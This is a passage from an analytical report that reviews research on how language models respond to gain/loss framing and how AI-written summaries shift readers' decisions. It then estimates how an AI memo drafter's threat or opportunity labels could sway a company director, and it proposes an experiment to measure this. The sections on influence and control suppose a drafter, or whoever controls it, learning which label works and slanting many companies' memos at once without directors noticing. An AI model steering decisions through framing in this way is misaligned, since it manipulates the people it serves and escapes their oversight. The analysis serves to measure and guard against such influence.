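Several recent studies tested whether language models answer differently when the same case is worded as a gain or as a loss. The studies did not test threat and opportunity labels, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model responds to the word "threat".

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 invented decisions, such as whether to accept a treatment or make an investment. One version of each case gave the chance of success (say, 80 per cent), and another gave the chance of not succeeding (20 per cent). The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

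The answer changed with the wording in 32.4 per cent of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6 per cent. Of the 2,153 answers that changed, 1,301 were "uncertain" under the success wording and "no" under the failure wording, and another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts make up 92 per cent of the changes, so when the wording changed the advice, the failure wording nearly always made it more discouraging. The threat wording of the Beijing loss memo, which also gave the odds of failure, had the same effect on students.

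Chance explains little of this. In a smaller test of three models, answers disagreed 7 per cent of the time when the wording was the same and 34 per cent of the time when it differed. But the three-way choice of answers may make the effect look larger than it is, because a small influence can change the answer of a model close to the border between "uncertain" and "no". Three people rated how risky each response made the decision seem, without knowing which wording had produced it. Their ratings averaged 3.51 out of 5 for the failure wording and 3.24 for the success wording.

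Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six models on problems like the disease problem, in which a model could keep a third of something for certain or gamble on keeping all of it. The models made 11,519 choices. When given no other text, every model chose the safe option less often if the problem described losses.

The two results are consistent if models tend to avoid whichever option the negative words describe most vividly. Those words described the action under consideration in the advice study, but in the gambling problems they described the safe option as a certain loss. A model given the sentence "we will lose 20 per cent of our customers" might therefore recommend either caution or a gamble, depending on which option the loss seems tied to.

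Chandramouli and Gernand also tested whether more information helps. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards about the options, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how much less often, in percentage points, each model chose the safe option under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
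| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

The information on the cards seems to have helped most of the models, but most of the details counted against the gamble. They could have led a model that often chose the gamble to choose it less, whether or not the model had become less sensitive to wording. The prompt format also differed when there were no cards. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from a disease outbreak described in terms of deaths, which closely resembles the famous textbook problem.

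The study also included 198 students, who decided for themselves how many cards to open. When they opened one card or none, they chose the safe option 69 per cent of the time in the gain problems and 49 per cent in the loss problems. There was no clear difference when they opened more. This can't show that information protects people from framing, because the students always answered the gain problems first, the loss problems had different subjects, and those who opened more cards may have been more careful anyway.

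Payne's *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025) tested five models in several scenarios, including a business one. The models chose among a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option, 25 times for each wording. The table gives the share of safe choices in the three civilian scenarios.

| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |
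| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |

The models differed in the merger scenario, so the average result is less reassuring than it looks. In the loss version, GPT-4o chose the riskier option 20 points less often and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning chose it 24 points less often, while the other three chose it 8 to 12 points more often. Only the two decreases were statistically significant. Payne suggests that the language of business makes models prudent, but a company that relied on the average to rule out an effect could still install a drafter that is affected by the wording.

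The championship scenario comes closest to using labels, since the gain version mentions an "opportunity" and the loss version mentions a deficit that "threatens to grow larger". But the facts also differ between the versions. The team is level in one and 15 points behind with two minutes left in the other, when any coach would take risks, so the 81-point difference is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

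### Do reasoning models avoid the problem?

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 AI models and 360 people chose between gambles for money. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were largely insensitive to whether the choices were worded as gains or losses, and usually chose the option with the highest average payoff. Conversational models, which answer directly, were highly sensitive to the wording, more so than the people were. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

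Other results are less encouraging. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, wording changed GPT-5's advice in 33.4 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 32.6 per cent, although Ge and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model. Both reasoning models in Payne's study responded strongly to the career scenario.

The tasks probably explain much of this. A model can calculate the answer to a money gamble with stated odds, and the calculation is the same in either wording. It can't calculate whether to accept a treatment, and it can rarely calculate how to respond to a cheaper dishwasher. Reasoning should therefore protect a memo best where the memo contains complete figures. All of these models have newer successors, so a company would need to test the one it uses.

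How the figures are stated also matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, about as low as the ordinary variation between repeated answers. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced it only to 22.8 per cent. The dishwasher company could easily apply this by requiring its sales staff to write "we expect to keep 80 per cent of our customers and lose 20 per cent".

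*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three small open models decide cases in law, medicine and ethics, then retold each case with the same facts but a different emphasis. The retelling changed the decision 28.6 per cent of the time on average. Ordinary paraphrasing also changed about 18 per cent of decisions, so a good part of this was general instability. Stressing different values, such as safety or free expression, changed decisions much more often than paraphrasing did, but using more vivid language did not.

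None of these studies shows whether a model copies a label from its sources into a memo. The model could repeat the word "threatens" from the head of sales without changing its recommendation, or drop the word and still recommend something more cautious.

### Does a summary keep the tone of its source?

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared the sentiment of texts with that of their AI-written summaries. Averaged across models, the summary's sentiment differed from the source's in 26.4 per cent of cases. A model also classified each text as positive, negative or neutral, so some of these differences may be classification errors.

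Complete reversals were rare. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives the direction of each change for four models. In summaries of product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In summaries of news interviews, many went from negative to neutral, and nearly as many from neutral to negative. Only about 1 to 2 per cent of product reviews changed from negative to positive.

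Other studies also find that models flatten the tone of a text. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 tended to make people's arguments more neutral when it rewrote them. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found statistically significant shifts in the themes of life-story interviews when they were summarised, though many were small. In *Soft Deception by Design*, a study of hotel reviews, AI summaries raised the apparent sentiment by up to 0.4 for bad hotels and 0.2 for good ones, so readers would see less difference between the hotels than guests had reported.

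A drafter with this habit would often weaken a label instead of reversing it. The head of sales might warn of a serious threat, and the drafter might describe it to the director as "increased price competition". That could matter more than changing "threat" to "opportunity", because the director may not realise that anyone is worried.

Strategic advice may be more slanted than summaries. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports a study of seven models that chose between opposing business strategies in 15,000 simulations, such as using technology to replace workers' tasks or to support the workers. The models usually favoured the same side whatever the company's circumstances, and in many cases still did so when researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic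 Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, notes that leaders might expect a model to give an unbiased outside view.

A drafter's preference for fashionable strategies could affect which label it chooses, even if it has no preference between the labels themselves. For example, a drafter that favours using technology to support workers may well describe new technology as an opportunity when writing for many different companies.

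### How far do readers follow AI-written text?

The largest reported effect comes from a study by Alessa and colleagues, which compared people who read an AI summary of a product review with people who read the original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 84 per cent said they would buy the product after reading a summary, compared with 52 per cent after reading a review. Alessa and colleagues describe this as being 32 per cent more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62 per cent in relative terms.

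However, the experiment had only 70 participants, and the researchers deliberately chose summaries that had drastically changed the framing, for example from negative to positive. Such reversals are rare, so an average summary would affect readers much less.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 2,004 people and four debated health topics. Some people saw a mock page of search results with an AI summary that stressed benefits, some saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. Each summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. The harm summary also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while the benefit summary did not clearly change either. The difference between the two summaries' effects was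 not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that people respond more strongly to bad news.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a much clearer difference. They took Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews and wrote opposite versions, so that a camera with a fast autofocus became one with a slow autofocus. The 278 participants rated each product before and after reading the summary, on a scale from 1 to 5. On average their attitudes moved 0.64 points in the direction of the summary. The study's fitted equation implies the following movements for someone with an average earlier rating:

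| | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary read before the customer reviews | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Summary read after the customer reviews | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

People had already read the seller's description, so they may have learned little from a positive summary. Wang and colleagues also changed the summaries' claims about the product. A director who learns that a machine does not work has better reason to reconsider than one who reads the word "threat". These figures are therefore more relevant to a drafter that misreports its sources than to one that only labels them.

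The order effect is more useful here, because directors usually read the memo first. Participants also rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. A director may likewise be sincere but mistaken in saying that the memo was only a starting point.

Evidence from managers is sparse. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), each participant saw a recent price chart, privately forecast the price a month ahead, and then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more conservative and more accurate.

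This experiment is good evidence that executives respond to AI-written text, but talking to a colleague and consulting a chatbot differ in many ways besides tone. It also covered only one share over one month. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports another randomised trial, in which 305 MBA students worked on a strategic problem and those with AI help generated more alternatives. Neither experiment varied how the AI described the issue. No published experiment appears to have given managers AI-written memos that differed only in a threat or opportunity label.

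### An estimate for one director

Without such an experiment, the best available estimate of label leverage has to use results from the older memo experiments. Label leverage is the number of decisions that change when a writer chooses one label over the other and the facts stay the same. It depends on how many issues the writer could really label either way and how often the director keeps the writer's label.

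| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Issues that reach the director each year | 40 | Assumption |
| Share that could reasonably carry either label | 50% | Assumption |
| Share of those on which the label survives the director's own reading | 60% | Assumption |
| Issues on which the label can affect the decision | 12 | 40 × 0.5 × 0.6 |

The assumptions are guesses meant to show how the calculation works. A label loses its effect if the director already knows the issue well or finds something in the sources that changes their view of it. There is no need to adjust the 60 per cent for directors who read the label and ignore it, because the experimental results already include such people.

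If opportunity wording raises the share of risky choices by d, then using it on all 12 issues instead of threat wording should add 12 × d risky decisions a year:

| Experiment | Effect of opportunity wording | Extra risky decisions per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing students, loss memo | +29 points | +3.5 | +0.8 to +6.1 |
| Executives, joint venture | +15 points | +1.8 | −0.7 to +4.3 |
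| Executives, lawsuit | −9 points | −1.0 | −3.8 to +1.8 |

If the Beijing result holds, the drafter would change three or four of the director's 40 decisions, which is a large effect for a choice of words. If the lawsuit result holds, opportunity wording would lead to about one fewer risky decision. The intervals reflect only the small samples in the experiments and leave out the uncertainty in the assumptions, which is probably just as large.

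Some of these figures are likely to be too high. The Beijing memos changed how the team leader stated the odds, so changing a single word might have a smaller effect. The calculation also compares a drafter that always writes "opportunity" with one that always writes "threat". If the company's human assistant would have used each label half the time, an AI drafter that always writes "opportunity" would change the label on only six of the 12 issues. That would add about 1.7 risky decisions based on the Beijing figure and 0.9 based on the joint-venture figure.

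But a label could also affect decisions that the calculation leaves out and the experiments on risk did not measure, such as how soon to discuss an issue or whom to invite.

### Influence without control

The change of sign in the table matters at least as much as the size of the numbers. Anyone who wanted to use the drafter to make the company bolder would need to know which label leads to more risk-taking, and the experiments disagree about that. The Hong Kong students took more risk under threat wording, by 38 and 49 points. On those figures, opportunity labels would lead to about 4.6 or 5.8 fewer risky decisions a year.

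A simple model separates influence from control. Let p be the probability that opportunity wording increases risk-taking by d on a given issue, and suppose that it otherwise reduces risk-taking by the same amount. The expected gain from writing "opportunity" on all 12 issues is:

12 × d × (2p − 1)

If p is 0.5, the expected gain is zero, however large d is. The labels still change decisions, but they push some towards risk and others away from it, so nobody can use them to get a particular result. With d at 15 points and p at 0.7, the expected gain is only 0.7 decisions a year.

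Unpredictable influence is still bad for the company, because two similar issues could get different decisions just because the drafter happened to describe them differently. But it is of little use to anyone who wants to manipulate those decisions.

The drafter gains more if it, or whoever controls it, learns when each label works. Suppose the executive estimates are right, and six of the 12 issues resemble the joint venture while the other six resemble the lawsuit. Writing "opportunity" on all 12 adds 0.9 risky decisions on the first six and removes 0.5 on the other six, a net gain of 0.4. Writing "opportunity" on the first six and "threat" on the other six adds 1.4.

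A human assistant could hardly learn the label's effect from experience. If about half of the decisions are risky, detecting a 15-point effect reliably takes about 340 decisions. This company has 20 open issues a year, so the assistant would need about 17 years. A provider whose AI drafter served a thousand such companies would see 20,000 open issues in one year. But it would also have to find out what each company decided, which many providers could not do. It would also have little reason to study the effect unless somebody wanted the answer.

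### What makes the influence larger

A drafter that selects facts as well as words can influence managers more reliably than one that selects only words, because the direction of the effect is clear. Bad external facts made the managers in Gooding's study see more of a threat.

Slanting many issues the same way also increases the influence, because the effects add up instead of cancelling out. If the Beijing effect holds and a memo without a label would fall halfway between the two wordings, each label moves the chance of a risky decision by 14.5 percentage points. An assistant that chose labels at random for the 12 issues would typically move the expected number of risky decisions by only about half a decision in either direction, while one that always wrote "opportunity" would raise it by 1.7.

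The difference is far greater across many companies. With a thousand companies and 12,000 open issues, independent random labels would typically change the total number of risky decisions by about 16, because random differences grow only with the square root of the number of issues. A single drafter with the same labeling habit at every company would change it by about 1,740. Each director would see fewer than two extra risky decisions a year, so none would notice anything odd.

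Using drafters from different providers might not help much. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the choices of leading reasoning models correlated with one another at above 0.8, as did those of the conversational models. The models in the strategy simulations also tended to agree. Human assistants have biases too, but they don't all have the same training, and a middle manager selling an issue has a personal interest that the director can learn to allow for.

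Finally, a drafter has more influence when the director reads only the memo. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, when the AI summary and the customer reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. The assumed survival rate of 60 per cent reflects how much the director relies on other sources. If the director stops checking them and the rate rises to 90 per cent, 18 issues are open to influence and the Beijing figure gives 5.2 decisions a year. If the director reads the sales emails before the memo and the rate falls to 30 per cent, the result is 1.7 decisions a year.

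Time pressure makes this harder, since a director uses a drafter to avoid reading forty pages. Reading two or three of the original documents on the most important issues might be enough, provided that someone other than the drafter chooses them.

### An experiment with executives

A direct test would give executives AI-written memos that differ only in the label. The researchers would first have a drafter write a memo about each issue from a set of source documents, and then edit it so that every version had the same facts and gave the odds of both success and failure. For the dishwasher company, the versions would differ in one place:

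> A rival has entered our region with a machine priced 20 per cent below ours. [This is a threat. / This is an opportunity. / no label] We expect to keep 80 per cent of our customers and lose 20 per cent.

If 50 per cent of executives approve a risky response after reading "opportunity" and 35 per cent after reading "threat", a version without a label is needed to tell whether "opportunity" encouraged them or "threat" put them off.

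Each executive would decide on several issues, with labels assigned at random, so that nobody saw only threats. The company should be able to gain on some issues and only lose on others, with equal average returns from the risky and safe options, to avoid the mistake in the Beijing loss memo. For half the issues, also chosen at random, the executive could open the source documents. The researchers would record the decision, the time spent, the documents opened and the colleagues the executive wanted to consult.

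The researchers should ask about threat and opportunity only after executives have made all their decisions, since asking earlier could draw attention to the label. They could then ask the executives to describe each issue in their own words. The measured share of descriptions that still matched the label would replace the assumed 60 per cent.

If about half of the executives choose the risky option, a study needs about 170 decisions for each label, or 340 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two labels. Testing whether the label's effect differs between gains and losses takes about four times as many, or 1,360 decisions with the threat and opportunity labels, because the test compares two differences. Memos without a label would add 680, for a total of 2,040. About 170 executives could supply these by deciding 12 issues each.

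Researchers would also need to learn which labels AI drafters choose when nobody edits their memos. They could give several models the same source documents, once with neutral wording and once with a sales manager's warning added, and count how many memos called the issue a threat, an opportunity or neither. Even a strong effect on executives would matter little in practice if drafters rarely used either label, but a weak effect could matter if drafters nearly always chose the same label.
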